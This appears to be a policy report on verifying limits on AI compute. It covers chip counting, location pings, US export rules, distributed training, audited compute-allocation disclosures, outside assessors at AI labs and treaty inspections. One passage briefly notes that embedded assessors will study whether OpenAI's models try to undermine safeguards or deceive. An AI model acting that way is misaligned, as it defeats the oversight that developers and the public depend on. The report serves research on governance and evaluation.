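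Peak arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how well a chip performs some jobs. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it can read its memory about 43% faster. A chip generating text often spends most of its time reading the model from memory, so an H200 can do the work of up to 1.4 H100s on that task. In training that depends mainly on arithmetic, the two are about equal. A developer with 100,000 H200s could therefore have 100,000 to about 140,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the workload.

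Memory size can vary even more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists sets of chips that each count as just under 16 H100-equivalents. A set of 17 Google TPU v6e chips has 544 gigabytes of memory, while a set of 50 older Nvidia A100s has 4,000. Epoch AI warns that even the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance.

The parties to a treaty could deal with this by running the same test jobs on every type of chip and publishing one conversion table for training and another for inference. A limit on research would use the training table. Some parties would still dislike their ratios, but everyone could check how they were calculated.

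The parties also have to define a chip. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* counts one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks as 72 GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU in the rack has two pieces of silicon, so counting those instead would give 144.

### Counting rented chips once

If a cloud company owns 100,000 chips and rents 60,000 of them to a developer, both might declare the rented chips, bringing the total to 160,000. Even careful analysts double-count chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated its estimate of the world's compute by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

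The State of AI Report avoids this problem by charting chips under their owner or operator and listing renters separately. A registry could do the same with one row for each serial number and separate columns for owner, site and user. Each total would use only one column, so it would count no chip twice. A cut aimed at developers would use the user column.

Rentals can change from hour to hour, so the user column should record GPU-hours. If two developers each rent the same chip for half of a month, each gets half a chip in that month's count. If both claim the whole month, the registry will show more hours for that chip than the month contains.

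The owner column also needs a legal definition. Epoch AI works out owners from suppliers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports, and says it applies no strict legal or financial test. That is good enough for research, but a company facing a cut would contest it.

### Chips that report their location

Inspectors can't visit every site each month, so several groups want chips to report their location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen therefore can't claim it is in Singapore, because its reply to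 a server there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found this approach much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and recommended combining it with a central chip registry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that its best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centers apart. The method could even place a chip in the wrong country, since Singapore is less than 20 miles from the data centers in Johor, Malaysia.

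The secret key is the main security problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, for example by having another machine near the server reply in the chip's place. A ping also cannot locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, but a registry can at least flag a chip that stops responding so that inspectors can look for it.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust and feasible way to verify location, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Its recommendations include making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having a certified third party run the servers so that the operator has no stake in the result.

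Nvidia already has a tool for this, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that non-US neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, would have to use it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data, but cannot change anything, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool works on Hopper chips, including the H100, but only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove their identity cryptographically.

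Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were worth 2.5 H100s, they would make up only a little over 1% of the world's compute.

### Location checks in US law

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but as of early December Congress had not passed the package. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lets the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies, timed pings and other methods.

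Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the department choose just one of these. The audits would only have to be "periodic", so an owner might know when to expect them. The department could also take up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports these points.

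The bill's bigger gap for a compute cut is that it covers only chips sent abroad, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The US government would need a second system for domestic chips before it could prove its own compliance.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes Foster's account easier to believe.

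Other objections are about security and privacy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a way into the systems that depend on the chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require mechanisms such as kill switches, so a company could still add one.

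Location data can also reveal where a company or government keeps its computers. The poor accuracy of pings helps here, because they reveal a chip's general area but not its building. Rivals would be reluctant to accept an agreement that relied on a cloud service run by one country's chipmaker, which is another reason for CSET's independent operator.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the AI Futures Project's Plan A against critics who fear a surveillance state. It compares the plan's registration and inspection rules for chip factories, large buyers and data centers to those that makers and sellers of controlled medicines already follow in the United States. The rules would not cover ordinary people's devices. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model on such devices would require linking 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and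 computers, which nobody could do in secret.

### The remote-access rule

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location often reveals little about who is using it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or certain other countries, or that are owned by companies based there. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centers count together if they share computing resources or workloads. A data center also needs authorisation if it starts selling such access after the chips arrive, and those that were already selling it have 90 days to get a licence. Computing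 used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, can qualify for an exemption.

Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s. That is a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's fleet, but 47 times MIRI's limit for an unmonitored site. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 750 H100s would reach MIRI's training ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 16 days.

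The rule would help fill in the registry's user column, because exporters have to keep evidence of how foreign data centers check who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need these licences if they report each shipment monthly, listing the product, quantity, TPP and final destination. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, so they can support a national total but can't be used to trace a particular chip.

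The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it the power to control such sales. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress may pass in the same defence package, has its own provisions on remote access.

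### How much compute could stay hidden

Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), and the plan's supporters think about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. It is plausible that compute is highly concentrated, because frontier developers want their chips close together and a few cloud companies own most of the world's supply.

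But nobody outside these companies can measure the total precisely enough to confirm a figure of 99%. Epoch AI's Oracle error was five times as large as the remaining 1%. Its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China is more than 3% of the world's roughly 20 million. Many of those chips may well be in large data centers that the Chinese government knows about. If so, the claim about large sites could be right, but the count would still depend on China declaring chips that its companies were not supposed to have.

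One percent is also a lot of compute. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 1% is 200,000, nearly as many as Anthropic was using at the end of 2024. At half the H100's peak 8-bit speed, they could together complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about six days. A verifier's chance of finding them depends on how widely the owner spread them. The table combines the detection estimates in MIRI's treaty notes with a power draw of 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

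| Chips per site | Sites for 200,000 chips | Power per site | How easily a government could find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 150 MW | Easily |
| 10,000 | 20 | 15 MW | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.5 MW | Unclear |
| 16 | 12,500 | 24 kW | With difficulty |

### MIRI's limit of 16 chips

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents at a site without monitoring. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities. Big data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, while owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the limit would affect very few hobbyists. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's training ceiling.

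The 16-chip limit depends on MIRI's training ceiling, which 64 H100s would reach in six months. That ceiling is 500 times lower than the largest training runs of 2025, which used roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to perform that much computation. Even 64 chips, with algorithms ten times as efficient, would take 25 years to match a model of that size. Such models have not caused a catastrophe, so the limit can seem needlessly low, but anyone who finds it too strict also has to argue for a higher training ceiling.

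MIRI acknowledges in its notes that the limit would probably be hard to enforce. It chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, although inspectors might eventually have to reduce it to 8. Governments could declare sites in stages, starting with those above 100,000 chips in the first ten days, then those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give intelligence agencies time to improve their methods, but it would also give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them.

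In the longer run, chips with secure built-in controls might let verifiers monitor them wherever they are. Ideal versions would take an estimated two to five years to develop, according to the notes. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of methods that governments that can't wait could introduce in about a year.

### Training spread over many small sites

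A limit on each site works only if small sites can't do much together. MIRI's draft therefore counts chips in different places as one cluster if their connection is faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they work on the same job. However, the second condition is hard to enforce, because an owner whose small cluster was discovered could deny that it was part of anything bigger.

Newer training methods need much less communication between sites. Rahman simulated a well-funded developer that spread a training run over many sites, each below the 16-chip limit, with ordinary internet connections between them. Much of the computing power went to waste, but the developer could still exceed every training threshold in current law and in MIRI's draft. Reaching $10^{24}$ FLOP was cheap by industry standards, while $10^{26}$ would take hardware worth billions of dollars.

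These results go well beyond what anyone has done. The largest published training run of the kind Rahman modeled used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about half of MIRI's ceiling. Rahman took the main efficiency estimates from experiments that trained at most 16 copies of a model in parallel, and extended them to as many as 250 times that number. It seems safe to conclude that such training could pass $10^{24}$ FLOP, since that needs only about twice the compute of the largest published run. The estimates for $10^{26}$ FLOP are much less certain.

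MIRI has since tightened its definition in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because a site with more memory can train a larger model on its own. MIRI says this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. In a paper published a month later, Rahman estimates the extra cost of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run at roughly 50%. Under either estimate, the main benefit is that a secret project would need more buildings and people, which makes it easier to discover.

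Rahman also rated the possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against a state | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
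| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

None of them rates better than medium against a state. Rahman recommends combining the first four with ordinary intelligence work, such as looking for large unexplained purchases. Scher and Thiergart reached a compatible conclusion in 2024, before the newest training methods appeared. They expected tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, partly because many sites would eventually be able to work together as a single data center.

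Whistleblowers may be the cheapest protection against a private company that cheats. A network of thousands of small sites needs technicians to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to illegal chip exports. Rewards would be much less useful against a secret government project abroad, where an engineer who talked might go to prison.

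## Checking how companies use their chips

Counting chips shows the size of a developer's fleet but not the share used for capabilities R&D. Lifland therefore proposes verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which each developer regularly reports how it used its compute and an independent auditor checks the report. Lifland argues that almost every plan to slow AI needs such checks, unless it switches the chips off, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break nearly any rule. VCAD seems feasible in principle, since the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that verifiers can check now or in the near future.

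### From the job log to the published share

Dean and Larsen would start with a database of every job that runs on a developer's chips. Each entry records the type of job, the type of chip, the time, and the number of GPU-hours. Entries for research jobs also list the owner, code, datasets, and any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. In one of their sample rows, a training script uses 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s.

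For each customer request, the log records an account identifier, the model used, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and whether the exchange is later used for training. It also records the text of the exchange, unless the developer has promised the customer not to keep it.

A hypothetical developer has 40,000 H100s and 24,000 newer chips that count as 2.5 H100s each. Its fleet equals 100,000 H100-equivalents, which can supply 72 million H100-equivalent hours over a 30-day month. The table summarizes the developer's log for that month, in millions of H100-equivalent hours.

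| Type of job in the log | Hours on H100s | Hours on newer chips | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 2.0 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| Inference for customers | 17.0 | 8.8 | 39.0 |
| Inference for the company's own staff | 2.0 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 6.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Total | 27.0 | 16.0 | 67.0 |

The conversion raises R&D's share of the hours from 16% to 21% because this developer does most of its research on its newest chips.

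Next, an AI classifier and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Of the 14 million R&D hours, they assign 7.2 million to capabilities and 6.8 million to other research. They split the staff's inference into 2.9 million hours for capabilities work, such as running coding agents that write training software, and 3.1 million for safety tests. The developer also trained on some of its customers' exchanges, which took 0.7 million hours to produce, so those hours count toward capabilities too. This brings the capabilities total to 10.8 million hours.

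The log accounts for 67 million of the 72 million available hours, which leaves 5 million for idle chips. An auditor would want separate evidence for that figure, such as power readings, because this calculation also counts chips with missing log entries as idle.

| Published category | Millions of H100-equivalent hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 38.3 | 53.2% |
| Misuse classifiers | 8.0 | 11.1% |
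| Capabilities, including customer exchanges used in training | 10.8 | 15.0% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 9.9 | 13.8% |
| Idle | 5.0 | 6.9% |

The developer narrowly meets a 15% cap, but only if the cap applies to all its chips. Capabilities work took 16.1% of the hours that chips were running, so the rule has to specify which total the cap applies to.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks, along with the methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. The report would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random by the company, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute reported as non-capabilities had really gone to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If 2% had, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise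 from the description that the project was capabilities work.

Companies may resist publishing this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Lifland considers public release desirable but not essential. A company could publish percentages without revealing the size of its fleet, and Anthropic has already published a rough split of its compute spending in its stock-market filing. Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure about the automation of AI research, so that outside experts can study the trends and risks. Publication also has a more direct use in a slowdown, because competitors are unlikely to hold back based on a report they can't read.

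The auditor has to check that the known chips did what the company reported, and that the company did not use other chips that it left out. For the known chips, the auditor can draw entries from the log and read the code and data behind them. Finding missing chips requires records that the developer does not control. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, the cloud companies' bills could supply many of these. (Rival governments would want evidence that depends less on any company's records, such as taps on network cables.)

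Cloud companies may also be able to detect when a customer splits or alters its jobs to avoid a rule. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, developed a detection method and concluded that it would probably work in practice, although changes in AI workloads could make it obsolete. The method helps with rules about a job's computational properties, such as its size, but would help less in deciding whether the job was safety research.

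The same log records which model handled each internal request, so an auditor could also use it to check whether researchers had used only models above a minimum age. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as such a rule or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the age rule has more lasting benefits.

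### Separating capabilities research from safety research

The hardest part of the procedure is sorting research by purpose. Suppose 3 million of the developer's 7.2 million hours of capabilities R&D went to projects that also made its models safer. If the developer had counted those projects as safety research, its published capabilities share would have been 10.8% instead of 15% for the same work.

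Many projects advance both safety and capabilities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, hoping to make the systems safer. Developers later used it to turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. A reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have called the work safety research and missed that it would become one of the most important capabilities advances of the following years.

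Reviewers also have no settled accounting standard to follow. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies only one earlier set of public guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute a project uses. This helps reviewers calculate a project's total, but to audit a capabilities cap they also have to decide what the project was for.

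Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capabilities R&D, so reviewers only have to decide whether a project does more than a minimal amount for capabilities, without weighing that against its safety benefits. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capabilities gains with compute outside the cap.

Safety research that needs to train or modify large models would suffer. Such research often improves the models in some way, so it would have to compete with commercial projects for the same 15% of compute. A company short of research chips would probably cut the safety research first.

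The AI Futures Project's publication requirement for safety research avoids the classification problem, because an auditor mainly has to check that companies published the work. The project chose a low starting minimum so that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could withhold pre-approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any capabilities advances. The government would raise the minimum only if the arrangement produced useful safety work without too much capabilities progress.

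Publication also has problems. Some safety results, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon, are dangerous to release. Competitors, including those abroad, could use any capabilities advance a company published. Research can also take months to produce anything publishable, but a cap requires a figure every two weeks.

The project considers a private version to be competitive with its main proposal. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capabilities insights in its best models. The regulator would adjust the minimum accordingly. This protects secrets, but it requires judgments about the compute's purpose, which publication was supposed to avoid.

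If compute for capabilities R&D is capped, it seems better to count work that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities R&D by default. Mistakes would then leave some safety research with less compute, rather than leaving some capabilities research uncapped. A regulator could exempt mixed projects that a company agrees to publish. Companies would mostly publish the projects with the least commercial value, which are also the ones there is least reason to restrict in a slowdown.

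### How large the error could be

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong motive to underreport their capabilities work. Besides misclassified research, they worry about compute held outside the company and about customer data that feeds back into training. They recommend that each report explicitly state that no work was misclassified and no outside compute was used.

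The figures can be wrong even if nobody lies, because staff who know that the company is close to its limit may decide every doubtful case in its favour. The invented developer's R&D and internal inference included 10.1 million hours of capabilities work and 9.9 million hours of other work. If its classifier mislabelled a tenth of each, the errors would almost cancel out and the published share would stay at 15%. If it mislabelled a tenth of the capabilities work and none of the rest, the share would fall to 13.6%, despite half as many errors. An auditor should therefore report the errors in each direction separately, rather than a single accuracy score.

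Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies made significant efforts to defeat the audit. When they summarise this claim, they do not say what the 6% is a percentage of, so the table gives the worst case under three readings for a company that reports 15%.

| What the 6% is a percentage of | True capabilities share | Research above the cap |
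|---|---|---|
| The compute reported as capabilities | 15.9% | 6% |
| The compute reported as anything else | 20.1% | 34% |
| The developer's total compute | 21% | 40% |

The last reading is the most natural, because the disclosures express every category as a share of total compute. Under that reading, a company could do 40% more research than the cap allows, and an auditor could not prove it. Six percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than its entire fleet two years earlier.

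An error of that size would weaken a cap but not make it useless. In the simplified model of progress used earlier, a true share of 21% would make progress about 2.3 times slower than with no cap, instead of about three times slower. The audit would also easily catch a company that ignored the cap and stayed near 64%.

The error matters more as the cap gets tighter. With a cap of 5%, an error of six points would let a company do more than twice the permitted research. A regulator could allow for the error by limiting reported compute to 9% to keep the true share below 15%, but an honest company would then lose two fifths of its allowance. These figures depend on the six-point estimate, which Dean and Larsen reached by argument rather than by auditing a real developer. Someone should test it in a trial before a government relies on it.

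### What outside assessors can see today

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outsiders examine their safety work from inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

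Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

A compute auditor would need some information that METR can't see. Research code often reveals a model's architecture, and an auditor can't easily check how much customer data goes into training without seeing that data. Anthropic could let an auditor read these records on Anthropic's machines under strict confidentiality, but this would go beyond its current terms.

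OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine its safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
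- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

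None of these announced assignments, at either company, is an audit of how the developer divides its compute.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI suggest what a compute auditor might be able to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

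Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

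Redactions can damage an outside review more than access rules do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions marked in the report. A later METR study found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings in this later study that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks.

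That study is the closest this work has come to the subject of a compute cap, though it measured the speed of research rather than the number of chips the research used. A compute audit should be easier to publish, since its main result is a few percentages. But if the company could redact the project descriptions and the unresolved discrepancies, readers could not judge whether the percentages were reliable.

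Reuters also reports concern that the companies choose their own assessors. Financial auditing has the same weakness. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A compute cap would probably need a similar board, or a regulator that assigns the auditors.

### Making a false report costly

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures through a channel where false reports can be punished, beginning with California's SB 53. This law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following that framework. The law does not require a compute breakdown, but a company that wrote VCAD into its framework could break the law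 by publishing a false breakdown.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026. If each of 26 reports in a year counted as a separate violation, the maximum total would equal about half a day of that spending. An investigation would embarrass the company far more than the fines would. The state's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, so the state is evidently willing to act against a leading developer.

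Federal law could displace this channel. In July, thezvi warned in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act would permanently override state rules and put a single Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement, so nobody could enforce the rules if that official was not interested. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) describes the override as limited to frontier model safety and catastrophic risk, but those are the subjects SB 53 covers. The sponsors' later decision to preserve stronger state laws would reduce the danger.

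Misreporting carries much heavier penalties in financial reports, so Dean and Larsen would move the figures there as soon as possible. Investors can sue over false statements that matter to a company's value. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its periodic reports, and an officer who willfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Dean and Larsen expect this sort of liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully themselves.

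However, securities law protects investors rather than the public. A company could argue that a few percentage points of extra research didn't harm its shareholders, at least until the truth came out and the share price fell. Unlisted companies don't file these reports, although they can still be liable for defrauding their investors. A statute that required accurate compute disclosures and set penalties proportional to a company's compute spending would be a more direct solution.

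Penalties deter a company only if it expects to be caught. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with potential whistleblowers, backed by legal protection and harsh penalties, might be enough to verify a company's compute allocation. If 100 employees knew that a company's report was false, and each independently had a 2% chance of disclosing this within a year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 employees, the chance would be 33%. Real employees' decisions are less independent, since they often share a loyalty to the company and own its stock.

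SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but only if their work involves assessing or managing safety risks, so an engineer who schedules research jobs might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would help because it protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. If companies included the compute figures in their financial reports, the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme for whistleblowers would also cover those figures.

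Auditors need to be able to hear privately from employees who want to report a false compute figure. Under OpenAI's current arrangement with Apollo, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That may be acceptable for a study of model behaviour, but it would discourage whistleblowers. Whistleblowing may also become less effective as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people will know what the chips are doing. Auditors would then have to rely more on the log, including its record of which agent started each job.

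## Checking use between rival states

Most checks on a company's compute report depend on its government, which punishes false reports and protects employees who speak up. But a government that wants the company to cheat can order a cloud provider to change its bills, choose a friendly auditor and imprison any engineer who talks. A rival state therefore needs evidence it can check for itself.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI researcher Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the state under inspection works with all its companies to hide violations and the inspecting state works with all its companies to steal secrets.

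### What each side has to keep secret

A data center operator has to protect its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. A rival that copied them would have the model without paying for the compute to train it. The operator also has to protect its training code, its data, its customers' conversations and any work it does for its country's military or intelligence agencies.

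The inspecting state has secrets too. If it revealed which records it planned to check, a cheating state could falsify the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to keep some of their model tests secret so that developers and other states can't prepare for them. A government also won't want to explain how its spies learned about a suspicious site.

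Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads, whose designs are secret. They built sealed instruments that analyse a warhead's radiation and show the inspector only yes or no. AI inspections need a comparable instrument for computations, which are far more complicated.

### Two goals and six layers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the inspecting state two goals. It has to verify that declarations of compute use are true and the declared uses are allowed, and that there are no large undeclared uses. The paper considers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes small companies and universities.

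Suppose a country declares a site with 100,000 chips and reports that it uses 15,000 of them for capabilities R&D. It could break the agreement by training a model on chips it lists as serving customers, running a secret job on chips it lists as idle, or building an undeclared second site. Chip registries and searches help only to find the undeclared site.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, describe six layers of evidence. In a full version, each layer would serve both goals.

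| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | The inspecting state may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips, for confidential analysis | Strong versions need redesigned equipment |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings to compare with the declared work | Trusted machines have to repeat some of the work |
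| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

Inspectors would compare the power that sensors measure at a site with the power its declared jobs need. If the site draws 150 megawatts and its declared jobs account for only 120, the remaining 30 could power about 20,000 H100s. Inspectors would first rerun a sample of the declared jobs to confirm that they were real and needed as much power as the operator claimed.

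Six layers are safer than one, but they add less protection when the same tactic can weaken several of them. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and all six were independent, the chance that they all missed it would be under 2%. But a government that limited a secret project to a few loyal people would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign intelligence at once. If those three always failed together, the chance would rise to about 6%.

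The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues think states could get around the other layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that inspections could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

### What today's hardware can verify

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in one another's data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In their report, led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool chips for a common purpose, because a shared institution can show its members what the chips are doing. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would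 still be hard to verify after five years.

Some current chips, including the H100, support confidential computing. These chips process data in protected memory and sign a statement identifying the program they ran. One state could supply a model and another secret tests, and both would see only the result.

The signature proves little if the inspecting state doesn't trust the chip. China might suspect that the US government had obtained Nvidia's keys, and the US would suspect that the Chinese government had obtained Huawei's. Nobody can check the complete structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and even that check may miss sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout.

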